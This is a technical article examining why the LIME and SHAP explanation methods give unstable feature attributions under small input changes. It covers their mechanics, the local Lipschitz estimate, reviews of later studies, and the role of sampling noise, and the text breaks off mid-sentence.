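# Instability of LIME and SHAP explanations under small input changes

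## How LIME and SHAP produce an explanation

LIME and SHAP explain individual predictions of machine-learning models. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Each method gives every input feature a number meant to show how much that feature contributed to the prediction. Both compute these numbers by running the model on altered copies of the input and recording the outputs. They don't need access to the model's internals, so the same code works for a random forest, a neural network or a scoring formula. Researchers call such methods perturbation-based explainers. SHAP also has faster variants for particular types of model; the variant that works on any model is KernelSHAP.

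LIME and SHAP can give clearly different explanations for two inputs that differ very little and get nearly the same prediction from the model. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argued that "similar inputs should give rise to similar explanations" and reported that most methods at the time fell short of this. The difference may come from random sampling inside the explainer, from settings the user chose, or from the model itself. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of how each method calculates its numbers.

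### What a feature attribution is

Suppose a lender's model takes twelve facts about a loan applicant, such as income, debt as a share of income and years in the current job, and returns the probability that the applicant will repay. It returns 0.90 for one applicant, and a loan officer wants to know which facts account for that figure. An attribution assigns a number to each fact. The number is positive if the fact raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it, and its size shows how strong the effect was.

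Raised or lowered compared with what? Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that every additive attribution method needs a reference point, stated or not, and conclude that no such method is free of assumptions. LIME and SHAP share one general form, which Lundberg and Lee call additive feature attribution. It describes an input by $M$ switches $z'_1, \dots, z'_M$, one per feature, each set to 1 for "present" or 0 for "absent", and approximates the model by a sum:

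$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

The numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_M$ are the attribution. LIME and SHAP differ in how they define an absent feature, which altered copies of the input they send to the model, and how they weight each copy.

For a model $f$, an input $x$ and fixed settings, the target explanation $\phi(x)$ is the attribution a method would return with unlimited samples. An actual run uses a limited number of samples, usually chosen at random, and returns an estimate $\hat\phi(x)$ of $\phi(x)$.

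### LIME, step by step

LIME looks for a simple model $g$ that imitates $f$ close to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $z$ runs over the altered copies, $z'$ is the same copy written as switches, $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that shrinks with distance from $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complexity, in practice a cap on the number of features. The altered copies and their weights together make up the neighbourhood. The software package departs from the paper in several places. For tabular data the steps below follow the LIME documentation and the package's source file, *lime tabular*.

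Before it explains any applicant's prediction, the LIME package cuts each numerical column of the training data at its quartiles. This gives four bins per feature, each with about a quarter of the past applicants, and the package stores each bin's share. An income of 42,000 might fall in a bin that runs from 31,000 to 45,000.

To explain the prediction for the applicant, the package assembles 5,000 rows by default, the first of which is the applicant's own. For each feature in every other row, the code draws a bin at random, with probability equal to the bin's share of the training data, and then picks a number inside that bin. It draws each feature separately, so a synthetic applicant can combine a trainee's income with forty years in the same job. The real applicant has no influence on these draws, and the synthetic rows are spread over the whole training population. If the user switches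 binning off, the package draws numerical features from a normal distribution centred on the training mean, or on the applicant if the user sets that option.

The model returns a prediction for each of the 5,000 rows, and the package then weights them. It recodes each row into twelve switches, 1 where the row falls in the applicant's bin and 0 where it does not, and measures the distance $d$ on the switches alone. With the default Euclidean distance, $d^2$ is simply the number of features on which the row and the applicant differ. The weight is

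$$\sqrt{\exp(-d^2 / w^2)}, \qquad w = 0.75\sqrt{M}$$

where $w$ is the kernel width, the setting that decides how quickly a row loses weight as it moves away from the applicant. The formula in the paper has no square root, so for the same width the package's weights fall off more slowly. With twelve features $w$ is about 2.6. A row that differs from the applicant on one feature gets a weight of 0.93, and a row that differs on all twelve still gets 0.41. Since a random row matches the applicant's bin about one time in four on each feature, the typical row differs on nine features and counts for 0.51. "Local" is a loose word under these settings, and the choice of width can change the answer.

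LIME then chooses a few features and fits a linear model to them. In the paper, Ribeiro and colleagues choose the features with LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients that pushes weak ones to exactly zero. They relax the penalty until $K$ features have entered and then refit those $K$ by ordinary least squares. Many descriptions of LIME repeat this, but the package's default is different. It adds features one at a time (forward selection) if the user wants six or fewer, and otherwise fits all the features at once and keeps those with the largest weights. An explanation has ten features by default, so the package uses the second method with default settings, and it uses LASSO only if the user selects it. The package's final fit is a ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients and shrinks them a little. Its coefficient for income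 estimates how much higher the prediction is, over the weighted rows, when income is in the applicant's bin than when it is in any other.

The procedure draws its rows at random, so each run uses a new set unless the user fixes a random seed. Even with a fixed seed, two calls on the same applicant with one explainer object use different rows, because the code sets up its stream of random numbers when the user creates the explainer and each explanation continues along that stream. Nearly every other step depends on the user's choice of bins, number of rows, kernel width, selection rule and number of features to keep, even if that choice is to accept the defaults.

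The model $f$ affects the coefficients through its 5,000 outputs, and their stability depends on how well a weighted sum of twelve binary features fits those outputs. If $f$ were exactly such a sum, any reasonably large draw would lead to almost the same coefficients, since every row would lie on the same plane. The more $f$ bends within the bins or lets features interact, the more the coefficients depend on which rows were drawn. Feature selection can magnify the effect. If the tenth and eleventh features are nearly tied, a slight change in the rows is enough to replace one with the other on the list. An early paper on the subject, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), warned that fitting a LIME explanation involves "sources of uncertainty that should not be overlooked".

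### The Shapley value

SHAP starts from a question in cooperative game theory: how should a group of players divide what they earned together? Lloyd Shapley's answer was to give each player the average of what that player adds on joining, over every order in which the group could have assembled. In SHAP the players are the features and the earnings are the prediction. A coalition $S$ is a subset of features that keep their real values while the method replaces the rest, and $v(S)$ is the model's output in that state. With $M$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

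$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $|S|$ the number of features in $S$. The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

As an example, suppose the lender's model uses only income and debt. It returns 0.90 for anyone whose debt is below 40 per cent of income. Above that level, it returns 0.90 if the applicant earns more than 40,000 and 0.10 otherwise. The applicant earns 42,000 and has debt of 40.1 per cent, so the prediction is 0.90. The values for absent features come from four past applicants, one for each combination of high or low income and high or low debt.

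With both features absent, the value is the average prediction for the four past applicants, (0.90 + 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.70. With only income present, the applicant's 42,000 goes into all four rows, and every prediction is 0.90. With only debt present, the 40.1 per cent goes into all four rows. The two high earners get 0.90 and the two low earners 0.10, which averages 0.50. With both present the value is 0.90. If income joins first it adds 0.20, and if it joins after debt it adds 0.40, so

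$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.90-0.70) + (0.90-0.50)\big] = 0.30$$

$$\phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.50-0.70) + (0.90-0.90)\big] = -0.10$$

The two numbers add up to 0.20, the gap between the applicant's 0.90 and the average of 0.70. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They show that only Shapley values combine it with two others: a feature missing from the input gets zero, and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, its attribution does not fall. LIME's coefficients are not guaranteed to have these properties, because LIME uses heuristic weights.

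### KernelSHAP and the background data

The four past applicants in the example are what the SHAP documentation calls the background dataset. Most models cannot accept a missing feature, so SHAP simulates one by filling in that feature's values from the background data. For small problems, the documentation allows the whole training set as background data, and for larger ones it suggests a single reference value or a summary made by clustering. This choice can greatly change the explanation. If a single past applicant with a low income and high debt replaces the four, SHAP assigns 0.80 to income and 0 to debt for the same model and applicant.

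Filling in values this way also ignores how features are related. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values through the expected prediction given the known features, which would mean filling in debts typical of people who earn 42,000. To approximate this, they assume that features are independent, so KernelSHAP fills in debts from people of all incomes. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions give the same Shapley values only if the features are independent. *shapr* (2025) presents a software package for the version that conditions on the known features.

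The formula itself is expensive. Twelve features form 4,096 coalitions, and with a hundred background rows a full calculation needs over 400,000 predictions for one applicant. KernelSHAP relies on a mathematical shortcut: the Shapley values are also the solution of a weighted regression. Each coalition supplies one data point, with its switches as the inputs and $v(S)$ as the outcome, and the regression fits the additive form $g$ to these points with weights

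$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

The weights are largest for coalitions with very few or nearly all of the features. With twelve features, a coalition of one has about 250 times the weight of a coalition of six. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so the fit must pass exactly through both. In the two-feature example, this fixes $\phi_0$ at 0.70 and the sum of the attributions at 0.20. The two remaining coalitions have equal weight, so the regression minimises $(0.20 - \phi_{\text{income}})^2 + (-0.20 - \phi_{\text{debt}})^2$ under that constraint. The solution is again $\phi_{\text{income}} = 0.30$ and $\phi_{\text{debt}} = -0.10$.

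KernelSHAP's regression differs from others of its kind only in the form of its weights. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) places it in a family of weighted regressions where each choice of weights gives its own coefficients, and only the Shapley weights give the Shapley values.

With few features, the program can evaluate every coalition, and the regression then returns the Shapley values without sampling error. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) derives this equivalence for the full set of coalitions. With many features, programs sample coalitions instead. The scheme in *shapr* draws them with probabilities proportional to the weights above and always includes the empty and full coalitions. Sampling saves considerable computation because each sampled coalition helps to estimate all $M$ attributions at once, as *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) notes.

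How many features can be handled exactly depends on the software. In a notebook from the SHAP project, the package gives the same values as a brute-force enumeration with four features. According to the notebook, the package is exact for small $M$ and samples for large $M$. The documented default budget is $2M + 2{,}048$ coalitions. That covers all 2,048 coalitions of eleven features but only about half of the 4,096 coalitions of twelve, so it is too small for the lender's full model, which has twelve features. The R package kernelshap is exact by default for up to eight features and mixes exact calculation with sampling beyond that.

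KernelSHAP therefore introduces randomness when it samples coalitions, but not when it enumerates them all. The background data can also introduce randomness. If a user picks a hundred past applicants at random as the background, picking another hundred changes the target $\phi(x)$ itself, even when every coalition is enumerated. The other settings are the sampling budget and, since version 0.47 of the package, a default rule that keeps only ten features. According to the documentation, an applicant with eleven features gets a zero for one of them even when the budget covers every coalition, unless the user changes the rule.

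The model's shape affects the regression through $v$. If each coalition's value were the sum of its features' separate contributions (an inessential game, in game theory), the regression would fit the values perfectly from any sufficient set of coalitions, and sampling would add no error. The values in the two-feature example are not such a sum, because income adds 0.20 alone and 0.40 once debt is present.

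### The same input twice, or two inputs close together

An explanation can be unstable in two senses. If a user explains the same applicant twice, changing only the random draws, any difference between the two lists is run-to-run variation. If the user explains two applicants who are nearly alike, differences between their lists are input-side instability. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure input-side instability with a local Lipschitz estimate, the largest ratio found near an input between the change in its explanation and the change in the input.

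*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) uses "robustness" for both sample complexity (how many samples a method needs) and stability. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant samples get little weight. Their claim concerns repeated runs on one input and doesn't address whether neighbouring inputs get similar explanations.

Either kind of difference can occur without the other. In the two-feature model, a second applicant has the same income of 42,000 but debt of 39.9 per cent instead of 40.1. The prediction is 0.90 for both applicants. For the second, the value with only debt present is 0.90, because the model predicts 0.90 at any income when debt is low, and the Shapley values are 0.10 for income and 0.10 for debt. Debt now counts in the applicant's favour instead of against, and income's attribution has fallen by two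 thirds. The program evaluates all four coalitions, so its results do not vary between runs, and both sets of Shapley values are correct.

Under LIME's default settings, two applicants whose values fall in the same twelve bins have identical switches and weights. Each applicant's exact figures appear in only one of the 5,000 rows. With unlimited samples, that row would not matter and the two target explanations would be the same. Two actual runs will still differ because they use different random rows.

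Writing $e(x) = \hat\phi(x) - \phi(x)$ for the sampling error of one run, the difference that a user observes between two neighbours $x$ and $x'$ is

$$\hat\phi(x) - \hat\phi(x') = \big[\phi(x) - \phi(x')\big] + \big[e(x) - e(x')\big]$$

A user who runs the explainer once on each of two applicants sees only the left-hand side. More samples shrink the second bracket but do not change the first. Fixing the seed makes every run repeat the same draws, so $e(x)$ is identical each time. This hides the sampling error from a user who checks by rerunning the explainer, but does not reduce it.

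## The evidence that nearby inputs get different explanations

The claim that LIME and SHAP are unstable goes back to a short 2018 workshop paper by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. They applied their measure, the local Lipschitz estimate, to LIME, SHAP and five other explanation methods. Later authors have reused the measure, replaced it, or cited the 2018 result as a known fact. The measure also picks up random noise from the explainers themselves, which affects how much the result proves.

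### The local Lipschitz estimate

The measure comes from calculus. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than some constant $L$ times the change in its input. With $L = 2$, shifting the input by 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.2, where both figures are straight-line distances. An explainer is a function too, since it takes an input and returns a list of attributions. There is no reason for very different inputs to share an explanation, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a local version of the property. An explanation $\phi$ is locally Lipschitz if, for every input $x_0$, there are numbers $\delta > 0$ and $L$ such that

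$$\|x - x_0\| < \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \|\phi(x) - \phi(x_0)\| \le L\,\|x - x_0\|$$

Both $\delta$ and $L$ can differ from one $x_0$ to the next. A large $L$ means that the explanation changes steeply around that input.

Nobody knows $L$ in advance for LIME or SHAP, so it has to come from an estimate. For continuous features the two authors search the surroundings of an input $x$ for the neighbour with the largest ratio:

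$$\hat L(x) = \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \frac{\|\hat\phi(x) - \hat\phi(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

Here $B_\epsilon(x)$ is the set of points within a radius $\epsilon$ of $x$, and they set $\epsilon$ to 0.1. (They print "argmax", which would return the neighbour itself, but they report the ratio.) In practice they searched a box, which is easier to search than a ball, and let each feature move by up to 0.1 on its own. With ten features, a corner of that box lies 0.32 from $x$.

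Small continuous shifts mean little when the features are categories. For such data they compare the input only with other members of a finite sample $X$, for instance the test set:

$$\tilde L_X(x) = \max_{x' \in X,\; 0 < \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\hat\phi(x) - \hat\phi(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

They call this a weaker notion because it can miss a nearby input with a very different explanation if that input isn't in the sample. It is trivial to compute once the explanations exist.

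The search version needs a lot of computation because LIME and SHAP have no gradient to follow and each point tried requires a full explanation. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the ratios found so far and picks the next point where that model predicts a high one. It allows 200 evaluations per input for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer. At LIME's default of 5,000 rows, 40 explanations require 200,000 predictions for a single test point. If an explainer always returned the same list for the same input, so short a search could underestimate the true maximum but not overestimate it, and the lower limit would make LIME and SHAP look slightly more stable than they are.

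The ratio depends on the units of the inputs, as the two-feature lending model from the previous section shows. One applicant has debt of 40.1 per cent of income and the other 39.9, and their Shapley values for income and debt are (0.30, −0.10) and (0.10, 0.10), which are $\sqrt{0.20^2 + 0.20^2} \approx 0.28$ apart. If the model takes debt in percentage points, the inputs are 0.2 apart and the ratio is 1.4. If it takes debt as a fraction, they are 0.002 apart and the ratio is 141. The units also change which inputs a given radius covers. In percentage points, a search within 0.1 of the first applicant cannot get past the threshold at 40 per cent, so it finds a ratio of zero. In fractions, the same radius covers debts from about 30 to 50 per cent. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not describe how they scaled the features of their tabular data, so it is hard to judge how near their neighbours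 were. They do warn that no single value of the estimate is ideal, and they use it only to compare methods.

The ratio also has no term for the model's prediction, although the motivating idea is that a change too slight to move the prediction much should not move the explanation much either. The search can therefore settle on a neighbour where the model's output jumps, as a random forest's output does at its split points.

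### What the 2018 experiments found

The opening illustration uses two classifiers trained on artificial data with two features. One is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes with a straight line, and the other is a two-layer neural network. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for the SVM. For the neural network, some neighbouring points received considerably different attributions, and LIME's attributions also often differed from SHAP's.

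The main tabular comparison used random forests, each trained on a dataset from the UCI repository, a public collection of benchmark data. Test points were drawn at random, the forest's prediction for each was explained with LIME and SHAP, and the search for the largest ratio was run. The number of test points is 200 in the text but 100 in the caption of the summary figure, and the rest of the paper doesn't resolve the discrepancy. The estimates are plotted, with no table of values. As an example, the paper shows one row from the Boston housing data beside the neighbour that the search returned. The two rows are extremely close and their attributions differ considerably, but the neighbour was chosen because it was the worst the search could find.

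COMPAS is a commercial system that scores defendants in the United States for their risk of reoffending, and the news organisation ProPublica published the data. Because the features are mostly categories, the paper uses the finite-sample estimate, with a logistic regression as the model and a test set of about 600 people. It shows the explanations for the pair with the largest ratio in the whole set. The set contains about 180,000 pairs, of which only those within the radius count, and a single extreme pair is weak evidence about the rest. If categories are coded as 0 and 1, any two people who differ in a category are at least 1 apart, so the paper's radius of 0.1 must assume some other coding, which the paper doesn't describe.

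The next experiment used a convolutional neural network that classified small images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added random noise to a digit three times and compared the explanations of the noisy versions with that of the original. The network's probability for the predicted class barely changed, but the explanations varied considerably, most of all for LIME and for occlusion, a method that covers parts of the image and records how the output changes. Because the noise was random, this result doesn't depend on a search for the worst case. That search also produced large ratios across 100 test digits, and small perturbations affected every method, LIME most. For images, LIME uses patches of neighbouring pixels as its features, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute its sensitivity to explanations that consist of a few such patches.

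The paper's last experiment used natural photographs and a ResNet, a much larger image classifier. It required too much computation to run on more than a few pictures. In the printed example, the network gives the class "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 for the original photograph and 0.7307 for a perturbed one that looks the same, yet the two explanations differ sharply. This is the paper's clearest example of an explanation changing when the prediction barely changes, but the explanations are saliency maps, which use the model's gradient, rather than LIME or SHAP.

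The paper concluded that current methods are mostly not robust, and that perturbation-based methods are "(unsurprisingly) more prone to instability" than gradient-based ones. A companion paper by the same two authors, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), proposes a network trained to produce its own explanations. In its test on an MNIST digit, added noise changed the predicted probability by no more than 0.0001 but visibly changed the explanations from LIME, SHAP and other methods. The paper states that most methods are not robust "even when the underlying model they are trying to explain is".

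The comparison with the self-explaining network is uneven. On several datasets, the network scored consistently and substantially better on the Lipschitz estimate than any other method. Its training includes a penalty that pushes explanations towards local stability, so its good score is expected. The network's gradients also allowed a stronger search for the nearby inputs that give it the worst score than was practical for LIME and SHAP, which should count against the network. But the network has the advantage of returning the same explanation every time for the same input, which LIME does not.

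### What random sampling adds to the ratio

The definition of local Lipschitz continuity concerns the target explanation $\phi$, but the search receives only the estimate $\hat\phi$ from a single run. As before, the observed difference between two neighbours is the difference between their targets plus the difference between their sampling errors, $e(x) - e(x')$. Suppose that the two runs use independent random draws and that the errors average zero over many runs. On squaring the observed difference and taking the expectation, every product of an error with something independent of it averages out to zero, which leaves

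$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi(x) - \hat\phi(x')\|^2 = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|^2 + V(x) + V(x')$$

where $V(x)$ is the total sampling variance at $x$, the sum over all features of how much each attribution varies between runs. If a limited sample also biases the explainer, the formula still holds with the average over many runs in place of $\phi$. It fails if the two runs share their random draws, because the errors then partly cancel, and a later section turns this into a way of removing the noise.

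Noise between runs can inflate the Lipschitz estimate when two inputs are close together. Suppose an explainer has ten features, each attribution has a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, and two inputs have identical target explanations. The total variance at each input is $10 \times 0.01^2 = 0.001$, so the expected squared difference between the two explanations is 0.002 and a typical difference is $\sqrt{0.002} \approx 0.045$, which a user would hardly notice. The Lipschitz estimate divides this difference by the distance between the inputs, so the noise alone gives a ratio of about 0.45 at a distance of 0.1 and about 4.5 at 0.01, even though the true ratio is zero.

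By contrast, if the target moved steadily by 0.5 for each unit of distance, this real change in the explanation would contribute 0.5 to the ratio at any distance. Adding the noise as in the formula gives a typical ratio of 0.50 at distance 1, 0.67 at distance 0.1 and 4.5 at distance 0.01. At that last distance, an explainer with a slope of 0.5 is practically impossible to tell apart from one with no slope.

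Searching for a maximum makes this worse in two ways. First, each evaluation draws fresh noise, and the search keeps the largest result. With normally distributed errors, the largest of 40 differences in the ten-feature example is typically between 0.06 and 0.07, compared with 0.045 for an average one. Second, the noise in the numerator stays the same size however close the two inputs are, so the ratio grows without limit as $x'$ approaches $x$, and an optimiser guided by earlier high ratios will move in that direction. A longer search brings the estimate closer to the true maximum when the explainer is deterministic, but a random explainer has no finite maximum to approach.

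The size of this effect on the 2018 estimates is uncertain. In a box that lets each of ten features move by up to 0.1, a point chosen at random lies about 0.18 from the centre, where the noise in the example produces a ratio of about 0.25. Forty evaluations are too few to explore ten dimensions thoroughly, and the search may never have got as close as 0.01. The effect depends on which points the search tried and how much LIME and SHAP varied between runs, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report neither. They did not control for the noise or test it by explaining one input repeatedly, and they do not give the number of samples per explanation or describe how they handled random seeds.

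The missing control matters for LIME because repeated runs on the same input give inconsistent explanations, as *S-LIME* (2021) shows. In the experiments of *GLIME* (2023), the inconsistency is worst when the kernel width is small. Comparing the linear SVM with the neural network does not replace the control, because LIME also varies less between runs when the model is close to linear. Stable explanations for the SVM and unstable ones for the network could be expected whether the explanation LIME estimates changed between neighbouring inputs or only the noise differed between the two models.

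SHAP's behaviour on the artificial data is better evidence. With two features, KernelSHAP evaluates every coalition. If the background set was fixed, its attributions contain no sampling error, and the differences between neighbours under the neural network are differences in $\phi$ itself. We can't conclude the same about the UCI results without more information. The Boston data have thirteen features, and at the package's documented default budget KernelSHAP would evaluate only about a quarter of the 8,192 coalitions.

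The MNIST experiment provides another check on whether sampling noise causes the instability, because several of its methods make no random draws. Occlusion covers the parts of an image in a fixed order, and gradient-based methods compute their result directly from the network. Sampling noise cannot explain why their explanations also changed, dramatically in the case of occlusion. It may still explain some of the gap in stability between LIME and the gradient-based methods, and so be part of the reason perturbation-based methods were judged less stable.

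### The same ratio at larger distances

In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) trained logistic regression and naive Bayes classifiers on 20 tabular datasets. For both types of model, the log odds that the model assigns to a class are a sum with one term per feature, so each feature's true contribution is known. They used LIME and KernelSHAP, with 5,000 samples each, to explain the log odds instead of the probability. They also tested local permutation importance, which replaces one feature at a time with values from other rows and averages the change in output.

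Their measure of stability was the local Lipschitz estimate. (Their printed formula has the model's output in the numerator, which would give all three explainers the same score, so the scores must refer to the attributions.) A lower value means a more stable explanation. The averages over the 20 datasets were:

| Model | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.17 | 0.172 | 0.191 |
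| Naive Bayes | 2.621 | 0.441 | 0.896 |

LIME had a higher (worse) value than SHAP on all 20 datasets with logistic regression and on 18 with naive Bayes. Values varied widely around the averages. With naive Bayes, LIME ranged from 0.014 on the Haberman data to 9.003 on the Seismic data, and SHAP did far worse than LIME on Haberman, at 2.105.

These figures are weak evidence about nearby inputs. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues compared each input with only three neighbours, made by adding noise from a standard normal distribution. They had also standardised the numerical features, so the noise typically shifted each one by about one standard deviation of its values in the dataset. In a lender's model, that is the difference between an average income and a distinctly high one. With ten features, the neighbours are usually about 3 units away, where the sampling noise in the earlier example would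 contribute a ratio of only 0.014. Unless the explainers' noise on the log-odds scale was far larger than in that example, the scores mostly reflect real differences between the target explanations of dissimilar inputs.

A correct explanation should show some of those differences, since one that never changed would not depend on the input. When the log odds are a weighted sum of the features, SHAP's target for feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i - \bar x_i)$, the feature's weight times its distance from the background average. Moving the input changes each attribution by $w_i$ times the shift, so the ratio of attribution change to input change cannot exceed the largest weight in absolute value. KernelSHAP also makes no sampling error on such a model. SHAP's 0.172 on logistic regression therefore largely reflects the size of the models' weights.

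LIME's higher instability values are probably related to how it bins features, at least if the group kept the default settings. A shift of one standard deviation often moves a feature into another quartile, where LIME's coefficient measures a different effect and may even have the opposite sign. High instability did not go with low accuracy. On logistic regression, the rank correlation between LIME's attributions and the true contributions averaged 0.497, against 0.396 for SHAP, and LIME was also ahead on naive Bayes. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues concluded that stability and accuracy are separate properties that researchers should study separately.

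They also raise a problem for any measure of this kind, including the one from 2018. An altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's predictions for such inputs can be erratic. The explanation may then change because the model is failing, and the measure cannot distinguish this from a failure of the explainer.

### Measures that leave out the ratio

Stability metrics don't have to divide by the distance or take the maximum. According to *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022), the most common one is the largest change in the explanation within a given radius, not divided by anything. For a random explainer, this removes the blow-up at short distances. In the ten-feature example, an input and a near neighbour would score about 0.045 however close they were, and searching for the largest change would give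 a somewhat higher score. The metric still includes the noise floor of about 0.045, which is the difference that random sampling produces even when the input doesn't change.

Taking an average in place of a maximum removes the selection of lucky draws as well. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, add small random noise $\delta$ to the input and average the resulting change in the explanation, which they call drift:

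$$\Delta_S(x) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[d\big(E(x), E(x+\delta)\big)\big], \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta_S(x)}$$

$E$ is the explainer and $d$ measures how different two explanations are. A score near 1 means that explanations hardly change under ordinary noise, which a lender is more likely to meet in practice than the worst nearby input an optimiser can find. If the explainer is itself random, the score stays below 1 even as the noise on the input shrinks to zero. A perfect score also doesn't guarantee useful explanations, as they acknowledge, because an explainer that gives every input the same list gets one.

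Their numbers are of little use for judging LIME and KernelSHAP, because they tested DeepSHAP, a SHAP variant for neural networks, and did not test LIME. One of the drift values they report for SHAP is negative, which is impossible for an average of distances.

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, also take an average, but they compare the order of the features and ignore the sizes of the attributions. For each test point they generate 100 neighbours and discard those that the model assigns to a different class. Their robustness score is the average Spearman's rank correlation between the explanation of the point and those of the remaining neighbours. The correlation is 1 if the features come in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. They object to the local Lipschitz estimate because it has no upper limit, which makes values hard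 to compare between methods, datasets and models. Their own score cannot exceed 1 but can be negative, although they write that it lies between 0 and 1 by definition.

Random noise tends to produce implausible rows, so they create neighbours by clustering the data, picking a real row at the centre of a nearby cluster, and moving each numerical feature part of the way towards it (5 per cent by default). Their scores were higher with these neighbours than with random ones. This suggests that some of the worst neighbours in the 2018 estimates, which could use any point in the box, may have been rows that no real person would produce.

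The 2024 paper did not measure LIME or SHAP. Vascotto and colleagues left both out because of their "known instability" and cited three earlier works. The first is the 2018 workshop paper, the second shows how to build a biased classifier that deceives the two explainers, and the third criticises additive explanations for failing to detect interactions between features. Neither of the last two directly addresses whether nearby inputs get similar explanations from an ordinary model, so the exclusion does not independently confirm the 2018 result.

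Their measurements are still relevant. They combined three methods designed for neural networks, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and layerwise relevance propagation, none of which relies on random sampling. On eight tabular datasets, with 0.80 as the lowest acceptable score, they classed between 15 and 99 per cent of the test points as not robust. A method without sampling noise therefore doesn't guarantee a stable ranking.

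### A direct comparison on neural networks

A year later they did test the two methods. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, were building a combined explanation from several models and wanted to decide which explainers to include. In an appendix they applied LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT to the same neural networks on five datasets and computed the rank-based robustness score. The averages over the test points, in per cent, were:

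| Dataset | Test points | LIME | SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 1,000 | 17.77 | 13.50 | 85.03 |
| Bank marketing | 1,000 | 33.11 | 10.29 | 78.74 |
| HELOC (home credit) | 500 | 22.80 | 9.34 | 84.23 |
| Cancer | 50 | 56.11 | 17.33 | 98.40 |
| White wine | 200 | 53.99 | 36.08 | 92.96 |

They treated any method below 50 per cent as highly unstable. SHAP fell below that threshold on every dataset and LIME on three of the five. They then excluded both from the combined explanation, reasoning that their instability could damage any ensemble that included them.

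The gap is very large, and it appears with neighbours that were close, plausible and in the same predicted class. It is the strongest of these later results against LIME and SHAP. However, the comparison favours DeepLIFT, because Vascotto and colleagues chose it after preliminary experiments in which it was more consistent than other methods for neural networks. Inputs in the same predicted class can also have different predicted probabilities, so some of the neighbours may have had noticeably different predictions.

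Here LIME is more stable than SHAP, whereas SHAP looked far more stable in the 2021 study. The two studies used different models, neighbours and measures. Rank correlation gives the order of trivial features the same weight as the order of important ones. For example, suppose one applicant's attributions are (0.30, 0.02, 0.01, 0.00, −0.01) and a neighbour's are (0.30, −0.01, 0.00, 0.01, 0.02). One feature accounts for nearly the whole effect in both lists, and the lists are only 0.045 apart in straight-line distance, but their rank correlation is 0. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues had pointed out this weakness when they adopted rank correlation, noting that when many features are unimportant, their order varies at random.

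Small random errors are enough to cause such reshuffling, but Vascotto and colleagues' 2025 comparison reports neither the number of samples used per explanation nor a second explanation of the same unchanged input. The number of samples determines how noisy each ranking is, and there is a strong incentive to use fewer. On the Adult data, 1,000 test points with up to 100 neighbours each come to about 100,000 explanations per method, which at LIME's default of 5,000 rows requires half a billion predictions. If two runs of SHAP on one applicant agreed no better than runs on two neighbours did, the 13.50 per cent would reflect the sampling and not the change of input.

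## The view that the instability is sampling noise

LIME can give different explanations for the same input. *S-LIME* opens with a demonstration in which the researchers trained a random forest of 500 trees to tell benign from malignant breast tumours, then ran LIME 100 times on one test case. Each run drew 1,000 synthetic samples and selected five of the thirty features. Only three features were selected consistently. The other two varied, and even the top three changed order between runs. The model, input and settings stayed the same, so only the random draws can account for the differences.

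On the sampling view, the apparent instability under small input changes is mostly run-to-run variation from random sampling, which enough samples would remove. Researchers have proved that LIME's explanations converge as the number of samples increases, and several improved sampling methods make repeated explanations agree more closely.

### How feature selection magnifies small errors

The features changed so much between runs partly because of the selection step, which used LASSO in the breast cancer runs. The least angle regression algorithm traces the LASSO solution one feature at a time. It starts with every coefficient at zero and finds the feature that correlates most strongly with the residual, the part of the model's output that the fit does not yet explain. It raises that feature's coefficient until a second feature correlates with the residual just as strongly, then adds the second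 feature. With a limit of five features, it stops once it has added five.

At each step the algorithm compares averages over the $n$ samples. For candidate features $i$ and $j$ these are

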